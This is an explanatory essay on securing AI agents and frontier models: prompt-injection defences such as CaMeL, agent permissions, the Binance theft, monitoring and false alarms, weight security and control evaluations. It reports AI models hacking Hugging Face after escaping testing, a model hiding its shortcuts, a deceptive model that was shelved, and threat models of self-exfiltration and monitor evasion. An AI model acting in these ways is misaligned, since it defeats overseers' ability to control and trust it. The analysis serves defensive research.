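The best figures for a payment agent come from Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, three times with each of two models. With the policy checks off and no attack, the agent completed 67 per cent of the tasks with one model and 71 per cent with the other. With the checks on, it completed 37.5 per cent with both. CaMeL kept the planning model away from untrusted text with the checks on or off, so the checks alone account for the drop.

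With only sixteen tasks, the margins of error are more than 20 points either way. But Garby and colleagues point to a similar drop in another system, TypeGuard, which went from 15 to 8 out of 21 messaging tasks when its developers switched on its policies.

The checks blocked every attack in the 588 attacked runs that finished. But only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off, so nearly all the protection in this test came from separating the planner from the reader. Separation worked so well because about two thirds of the attacks needed an action that the user's task would never include, such as a transfer when the user had asked for a summary of last month's spending. Attacks on the payment agent belong to the other third, because its job is to send money and its plan will usually contain the step a thief wants. The test also used the benchmark's fixed attacks, which had made so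 many of the retested defences look good.

Results for all 97 AgentDojo tasks vary with the model and the set-up. Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 49 of them when nobody was attacking. Another 22 failed with both CaMeL and their extension of it because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planning model might fix. Both systems wrongly blocked another 17. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 tasks, while the paper's own design completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

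Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from its design rather than its policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, so someone must first document exactly what each tool will return. For a payment system with a dozen functions, this is a modest job that the firm does once. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen is harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to such agents, but two attacks that falsified what appeared on the screen still succeeded.

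Newer designs give up less for security. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) needed no separate planner, blocked all but one injection, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. Garby and colleagues built an agent that completed between 65 and 75 per cent of the banking tasks with its checks always on. Its plan can mark certain outside data as acceptable before the agent reads any of it. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

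Both failures involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and pay whatever it said, and the attacker had replaced the file. No label can settle this case, because the user did let whoever wrote the file decide what to pay. A firm can forbid such requests or accept the risk.

The tracking can also fail. Garby and colleagues found places where CaMeL's labels go missing, and a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, which could leak a secret one bit at a time. They therefore wrote machine-checked proofs that their own system keeps track of its labels. The proofs assume that someone has labelled the sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive action.

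The table compares the two kinds of defence for the payment agent, assuming a policy that allows payments only to accounts on the firm's approved list.

| What happens | Model trained to rank its sources | Policy that tracks data |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text orders a payment to a new account | Usually ignores it, but a persistent attacker may get through | Refuses |
| An invoice gives a false account number | May pay, since there is no order to ignore | Refuses |
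| A supplier really does change banks | May pay correctly | Refuses until a person updates the list |
| The manager says to pay whatever a file says, and a thief edits the file | Probably pays | Refuses, unless the firm has made an exception |

The policy does better in every row except the third, where it creates work for someone. A firm can use both and probably should, because a model that ignores most planted instructions will trigger the policy less often.

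### Whose permissions does the agent use?

Labels record where data came from. The firm also has to decide whose authority the agent acts with. The easiest option is to let the agent use an employee's login. It can then reach everything she can, and its actions look like hers in the records. A more careful firm gives the agent its own identity, with permissions that cover one job and expire when the job is done.

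Least privilege, one of the measures in NIST's request for advice on securing agents, is harder to apply to an agent than to a clerk because nobody knows in advance which files an open-ended task will need. This makes it tempting to grant access to all of them.

Commercial products leave much of this to the user. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a platform that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched in August. The platform lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on a customer's account and has no built-in limit on losses. Customers can set limits on a subaccount, which is a sensible form of least privilege, but they have to do this themselves.

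Permissions get more complicated when agents give work to other agents. If the agent that reads the inbox passes an account number to the agent that pays, the second agent may treat it as coming from the first and overlook that a stranger supplied it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes enforced limits on what one agent can delegate to another. The researchers tested these limits on 609 combinations of task and attack by inserting the attacker's action directly, as though the model had already been fooled. This test measures the controls around the model, which is what a security engineer would want to know about, but tells us almost nothing about the model's training.

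### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The company's incident report, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes five months of preparation:

- **June:** an engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with.
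- **September:** a fake company interviewed a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and asked him to download a coding test. It contained malicious software.
- **20 October:** the attackers used his computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that authorises transfers. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they then moved on to others, including bitcoin.

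The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new thing about the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission among the other elements, and says that "none of it required a model". He argues that people have spent years asking what hackers could do with their own AI, but few have asked what hackers could do with their victim's.

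Segal seems to be right about the other steps, which are all familiar from earlier thefts. It is less clear how much the AI tool mattered. Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, has said that the theft may be connected to overly broad access the company granted when it introduced its internal AI tools, but InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that the final technical cause is not yet established. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that Binance now plans to cut employees' access back to what their jobs require, which would restore the least privilege it had relaxed to get more out of AI.

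If the attackers gave the tool orders directly from the engineer's computer, neither of the defences against prompt injection would have helped much. A model that ranks its sources would have put those orders near the top because they came from a real employee's account, and labels on the data would have shown that same origin. Authentication can prove which account sent an order, but not that the employee was the one using it. The remaining defences are to limit what any one account, and any tool working for it, can reach, and to require a second person to approve the largest transfers.

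Segal advises running a stranger's code only on a disposable virtual machine, which costs nothing and would have "removed" this route of attack whether or not the engineer suspected anything. Babcock and colleagues described this light containment in 2017, and here it would protect a company from an attack made through a job interview.

### Was the model deceived, or does it lack good values?

Christiano predicted in 2016 that alignment failures would show up first as security failures. Jailbreaks look like good evidence for his prediction, but only if they are alignment failures, and people disagree about that.

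One answer is that the model was merely deceived. Good people fall for confidence tricks, and we don't usually conclude that they wanted to give their savings away. KataGo is a clearer example, because its training rewarded it for winning at Go and it still lost 97 per cent of its games to an opponent that had found its blind spot. Nobody would conclude from those losses that its goal was to lose. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accordingly argues that an aligned system that attackers can exploit "would not necessarily pose a danger", and that exploitable systems are a greater concern when they help to train or check other systems.

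The other answer is that many jailbreaks would not work on anyone who cared about the outcome. A chemist who didn't want people poisoned would not hand over a recipe just because a stranger phrased the request unusually. If a model refuses the plain request but grants the oddly phrased one, it may have learned which requests to refuse without learning why. Wei's explanation fits this answer, since a model whose helpfulness can override its caution has its priorities wrong. Lin and colleagues also treat a model's excessive trust as an alignment problem that attackers exploit.

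It helps to ask whether the action would have been right if everything the attacker said had been true. If the supplier really had changed banks and the firm had approved the change, paying the new account would have been correct, so an agent that falls for that story has made a mistake about the facts. If a user claims to be a novelist and asks for working instructions for a nerve agent, the instructions would work for anyone who read the book, even if the claim is true. The claim therefore doesn't excuse a model that supplies them, and the fault lies in its values or in its failure to think through the consequences.

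By this test, most prompt injections are deceptions, and jailbreaks are a mixture. The two faults need different remedies. More and better training might teach a model to care about who could use a dangerous recipe. But the payment agent can't learn from training whether a particular supplier changed banks last week, so someone will have to phone the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email.

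## Where do safety plans now use security practice?

In their plans for more capable AI, large developers still try to train models to pursue the right goals, but they now also add controls that should limit the damage if the training fails. These controls follow the same principle as the phone call to the supplier, which protects the firm whether or not someone has fooled the agent.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan. Its first author, Rohin Shah, had earlier wanted to secure a hostile AI only as a last resort, and the plan likewise starts with training. The second line of defence is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, in case it still has the wrong goals. Researchers now call work on this second line AI control.

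### The model as an insider

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who the adversary is, if there is one. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. Mistakes have no adversary, because the AI doesn't realise it is causing harm. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, companies and AI systems, without any one of them being at fault. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because ordinary engineering practices such as testing should catch most mistakes.

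This gives a fairly clear answer for the payment agent that found an old account number. If it believed the number was right, it made a mistake. If it knew the firm wouldn't want the money sent there and sent it anyway to clear the overdue list, it was misaligned, even though it had no selfish goal. The answer is less clear in practice, because Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include a bias that training has left in the model as a kind of instinct.

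Most of the controls would be familiar to a bank's security staff. The AI gets its own identity and only the access its work requires. Software looks for behaviour that resembles an attack, and logs help people to investigate and recover. Shah and colleagues think that developers can restrict an AI system's access much more tightly than a staff member's, because the AI usually does a narrower job. For example, a company could let a coding agent read anything on the internet but write to only a few approved sites. Human programmers do too many different things to work under that rule.

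Shah and colleagues also want a sandbox, but they expect an ordinary one to fail eventually because its security depends on a lot of code, which is bound to contain bugs. They suggest cutting the model off from everything except one narrow interface, then proving that the small amount of remaining code is correct. Such proofs take much less work now than when they wrote.

They call their thinking about these measures "particularly tentative", and they limit the plan's scope. It covers AI that performs at least as well as the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work. They assume that AI won't improve in sudden large jumps, so the defences need to hold only against the next few generations of models. Christiano gave Wei Dai a similar answer in 2016, saying that no system has to withstand an attacker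 of unlimited ability. Both positions have the same weakness, which is that the defenders must notice when the assumption stops being true.

### Inside the model or outside it

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues for treating models as insiders to the companies that use them. He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment" and asks what engineers can do without solving it. He urges caution because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, without assuming that models are malicious.

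Engineers can't trace a model's faults the way they trace faults in ordinary software, and Nadella thinks that using one model to watch another doesn't fully solve the problem. A company may end up with an opaque model inside an opaque system that directs its work, and another opaque model watching both, which he calls "nested black boxes". He therefore wants the controls on what a model can access and do to be outside the model. He traces this idea to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

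Microsoft sells much of the software that would go around the models, so the advice suits its business. It is still sensible for a company that can't retrain the model it uses. But a company can set alignment aside only if some other control catches the harm. The firm's approved list, for example, wouldn't stop the agent from paying a disputed invoice.

A month earlier, Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its own models that takes the opposite approach. In *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, Gibson (2026) describes rules that neither users nor the businesses deploying a model could override. The table compares some of these rules with what Nadella asks for.

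| Aim | What the draft code requires of the model | What Nadella wants outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Being able to stop it | It doesn't resist correction or shutdown | An authorised person can pause it or shut it down mid-task |
| Keeping it to its task | It doesn't expand its goals beyond the request | The organisation decides what it can reach and do |
| Knowing what it did | It keeps its reasoning visible and hides no actions | Tamper-proof records that don't rely on its own account |

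The rules in the middle column are security rules, but they work only if training gets the model to follow them. Soares and his colleagues had no complete design for an AI that accepts shutdown, and writing the requirement into a code doesn't produce one. The measures in the right-hand column would work on a model that ignored the code, as long as it couldn't bypass them, but they can't make a model honest about why it did something.

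The code also covers work that one model hands to another. Any secondary agent must operate under limits at least as strict as the first model's and must also accept shutdown. Otherwise, a model could obey every limit on itself but give the forbidden part of the job to a helper.

Some of the red lines also block legitimate work. The code forbids any help with a cyberattack, including writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. Security teams write exploits too, to find out whether a flaw in their own systems is serious. Anthropic deals with this by restricting its Mythos models to approved organisations, and Shah and colleagues likewise recommend restricting dangerous abilities to vetted users. A model often can't tell from a request whether the user is an attacker or a defender, so it makes sense for someone to check who the user is.

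Microsoft planned six weeks of public consultation on its draft AI code of conduct and intends to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. The draft describes "containing, controlling, and aligning" superintelligent systems as one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026). In the 2010s, containment and alignment were mostly the work of different people.

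### Monitors and false alarms

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and tools, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports the attack under a heading about OpenAI and Anthropic models that escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

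The models were insiders at OpenAI but outside attackers to Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, but it may not have been able to tell whose models were responsible. A developer can more easily trace an attack to its own models if each model acts under its own identity and leaves records that it can't alter. Those records are most useful if someone reads them before the victim announces the attack.

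No person can read everything that thousands of agents do, so developers use other models as monitors. Such monitoring has a problem long familiar from intrusion detection, which watches a computer network for signs that an attacker has got in. Attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms and ten real ones each day, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. Staff who investigate alarms all day without finding anything will soon stop looking carefully.

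Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring in stages. A monitor that takes little compute checks everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a better one that takes more. A second monitor with the same error rates but independent errors would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to 100 and keep nearly all the real ones, leaving people about 110 cases to examine. But if the monitors are similar models, the second will probably miss much of what the first missed. Shah and colleagues also warn that a monitor may itself be misaligned and deliberately fail to report problems.

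They want the response to depend on how reliable the alarm is. They think shutting a system down is so disruptive that even a high-confidence alarm should usually lead to a detailed audit first. Stopping can also be dangerous. If a self-driving car is heading for a wall, someone or something still has to steer it after its next action is blocked.

An AI that intended to do harm later might make itself impossible to replace. Shah and colleagues suggest regular drills in which a safer system takes over. Banks similarly make staff take holidays without access to the bank's systems. A drill would show whether the company can manage without the model. The replacement may also find something the model had been hiding, though this is unlikely if it is another copy of the same model.

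Developers can also examine what happens inside a model they suspect, an advantage that banks lack with human suspects. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of the company's models, shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, but the team was making progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models.

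An intrusion detector records only what an attacker does. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity might detect a plan before the model acts on it, or detect that the model's written reasoning leaves something out. Google's training run, in which a model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts, shows why detecting such omissions would be valuable. But a translation of internal activity can be wrong, and people have no complete account of the model's workings to check it against. Anthropic's team said that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Security engineers treat intrusion detection similarly, using it to back up locks and permissions rather than replace them.

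Training a model against these monitors could have the same result as Google's training run. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend training a model with one set of methods and checking it with another. They note that the checks can still influence the model somewhat, for instance if a developer makes several versions and keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms. They expect this effect to be small, which seems reasonable if the developer is choosing among five versions but less so if there are 500.

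### Guarding the weights

These controls apply to a model on its developer's computers, but a thief who copies its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without any monitoring or restrictions. Running it is also cheap. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the cost of training GPT-4 at a reported $78 million and the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

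RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials and staff at AI companies, about how to prevent such a theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

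| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password, least privilege, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stored only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Sensitive access needs several people's approval, interfaces that resist copying |
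| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |

The fifth level, SL5, is for systems that can withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable institutions in the world.

SL3 is the first level that covers attacks by insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The measures against insiders also work against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account, as the Binance thieves did. At SL3, RAND mainly advises reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and having everyone else use the model through software that prevents copying.

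The SL4 limit on how fast data can leave descends from Lampson's idea of slowing a leak that one can't close. The limit suits model weights because they are so large. A one-terabyte model would take more than three years to leave through a connection that carries 10,000 bytes a second. But that connection carries only about 2,000 words a second, enough for a few dozen users at a time. A commercial service might need a thousand such connections, and a thief who controlled all of them could take the weights in about 28 hours. The limit therefore protects a model much better when few people use it.

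The same limit would slow down a model that tried to copy itself out. RAND was writing about human thieves, but Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help it take its own weights. A model that writes or maintains software for the servers storing its weights already has much of the access that RAND's attackers must first gain. Weight security is therefore one of the few measures that protect against both human attackers and the model itself.

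Securing the weights doesn't protect the knowledge of how to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to methods for improving AI systems, and identifies 44 ways to attack them. These methods are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. A page of notes would pass through the slow connection in about a third of a second. No one can secure weights that a developer has chosen to publish, either.

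Most commitments to protect model weights are part of wider safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and has revised it repeatedly since the first version in September 2023. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The company publishes the changes and has a separate policy for staff who want to report violations. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes so fast, but it also lets a developer change a commitment that has become hard to keep.

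Little is publicly known about how far any developer meets RAND's higher levels. RAND never intended them as a compliance regime, and it accepts that companies can't responsibly publish everything about their defences, since the details would help an attacker. Outsiders therefore have to take a company's word or rely on an inspector who can keep the details confidential. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, adds some legal pressure by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing it will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

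### Deciding what to release

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

A security engineer would call the second problem a failure to respect permissions, and would first remove some of the model's permissions. That works for a company using one agent for one job, but OpenAI has millions of customers who each decide what the model can access, and many will give it too much access. A developer in that position has a stronger reason to fix the model itself. Here a test of the model's behaviour served as a security gate, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

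Anthropic then postponed a release of its own. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". These decisions suggest that the tests can affect what companies do, even when a delay costs them money. They also show that developers still decide for themselves whether their models are good enough.

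Shah and colleagues would like a developer to support such a decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They describe four kinds for misalignment:

- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried.
- **Control:** if the model tried, people would notice and stop it in time.
- **Incentives:** the training gave the model no reason to pursue the wrong goal.
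- **Understanding:** people know enough about the model's workings to certify that its outputs are safe.

In 2025 they thought arguments from inability were appropriate for current models but might not be for much longer. Such an argument is harder to make about models that have broken into another company. They said the field was far from any argument based on understanding, and Anthropic's interpretability team has since found a complete explanation difficult. An argument from incentives requires evidence that good behaviour in training will carry over to new situations, and nobody knows how to show this convincingly. Control is therefore the most practical of the four for now, although it depends on monitors and limits that a more capable model might defeat.

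A developer can gather evidence that its control measures work by attacking them. In a control evaluation, a red team instructs or retrains the model to try to cause harm, and the developer sees how far the model gets. When testing defences against misuse, Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because real attackers may put in much more effort than the red team.

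Anthropic has automated part of this work. In February 2026 it set a goal of automatically finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders to find such jailbreaks. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. In the 2025 retest of 12 defences, people had still beaten the automated attacks. Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result itself, which is normal in managing a project but does not replace an audit.

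Antipov (2026) reports in *Конец света отменяется* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed at the end of September 2026 to four levels of control over their models after a series of alarming incidents. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including these four, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

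Accountants use the term "internal controls" for measures such as double-entry bookkeeping and the rule that two people must approve a large transfer. Bank auditors check that these controls exist and that people follow them; they don't try to judge whether each clerk is honest. An AI auditor could likewise check a company's controls without settling whether its model has good values. But auditors need standards to compare a company with, and these AI auditors will start work a month before the minimum standards are due. The companies will also choose and pay them. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but professional rules and legal liability restrain them, and AI auditing has had little time to develop either.

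### The institutes that dropped "safety"

Governments changed their vocabulary before companies did. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" when it turned its AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The work changed too. The British government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal misuse together with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The American centre concentrates on risks it can demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems, including whether they contain backdoors.

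Critics of the word "security" worry that it narrows the subject to misuse and the national interest. That could leave out harms that involve no attacker and no threat to a state, such as a model rejecting qualified job applicants because of their names. An institute that serves national security may also look harder for faults in a rival country's models than in its own country's, although a model with the wrong goals is dangerous whichever country it comes from.

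The criticism is right about bias, which the British government explicitly removed from the institute's priorities. It is weaker on misalignment, because the renamed AISI has tested whether models recognise alignment evaluations and studied whether people will still be able to monitor them. In July 2025 it also launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. NIST likewise counts misaligned models as a security threat. The British and US governments have in effect widened "security" to include the AI itself as a possible adversary.

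Neither institute has taken on the question of whose values an AI should serve, which Soares had left partly open. A security agency normally answers to one government and takes that government's interests as given, so it is unlikely to provide an answer.

### A thousand clerks and a thousand copies

Nadella finds it useful to compare models to insiders because companies know how to manage insiders. But models differ from employees in ways that make some of companies' usual controls stronger and others much weaker.

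Banks have developed controls that keep losses from theft tolerable, but they have never had to deal with an entire workforce that turns dishonest at once. Copies of an AI model could create that problem because they can all share the same flaw. If one clerk in 100 will steal given the chance, a bank with 1,000 clerks can expect about ten thieves, and it can budget for that many every year indefinitely. Suppose the bank instead runs 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a hidden flaw that makes it steal. The expected number of thieves is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000, all at work on the same day.

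The two-key rule is weakened the most. If one clerk in 100 is a thief, and clerks are dishonest independently, the chance that both key-holders are thieves is one in 10,000. With two copies of the same model it is still one in 100, because the flaw that makes one steal is also in the other. Copies of a model can also act together without communicating, since each tends to do what the other would do in its place, whereas human conspirators have to find each other and risk betrayal.

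Nadella proposes using different models so that none checks its own work. This helps, but probably by less than you would expect from the number of models, because developers train on much of the same text with similar methods. Some of the jailbreaks that Zou and colleagues found in 2023 using openly available models also worked on commercial ones. A person is a more independent second key-holder, at least for the few transfers large enough to justify the time.

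AI has an advantage over a human clerk in testing. A developer can give a model 10,000 separate opportunities to steal, making sure it remembers none of the earlier ones. If it never steals, its true rate of theft in such situations is very probably below three in 10,000. This is much stronger evidence of honesty than any clerk could offer. But it applies to real work only if the model behaves there as it did in the test, and a model that recognises tests may not. Even a rate of three in 10,000 would mean 300 thefts in a million payments.

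A developer can also correct every copy of a model at once, whereas a bank has to retrain its clerks one at a time and can't check what they learned. But retraining can teach a model to hide a fault, and it makes the model's past record weaker evidence of how it will behave. A clerk with 20 years of honest service is still the same person, while a new version may replace an AI model every few months. Because the new version has been trained differently, its predecessor's good conduct is only indirect evidence about it.

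The comparison fails most clearly on deterrence. A bank's logs catch some thieves and deter many others who would otherwise be tempted, but a log doesn't deter a model that is indifferent to the consequences of being caught. Yampolskiy and Fox expected punishment to fail against a very powerful AI, but it also fails against much less powerful systems if they are indifferent to any loss.

A developer could try to make a model want to keep running, so that the threat of shutdown would deter it. But the model would then also have a reason to disable its off switch and to hide anything that might lead someone to use it. Microsoft's draft code requires models not to resist shutdown at all. Developers who want a model to accept correction calmly therefore can't use fear to control it.

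Deterrence still works on the people who build and deploy the model. Fines can make developers more careful about what they release, and the prospect of liability can make companies more careful about which permissions they give an agent. Nadella tells companies that they are still responsible for what a model does on their behalf, whatever assurances its provider gives.
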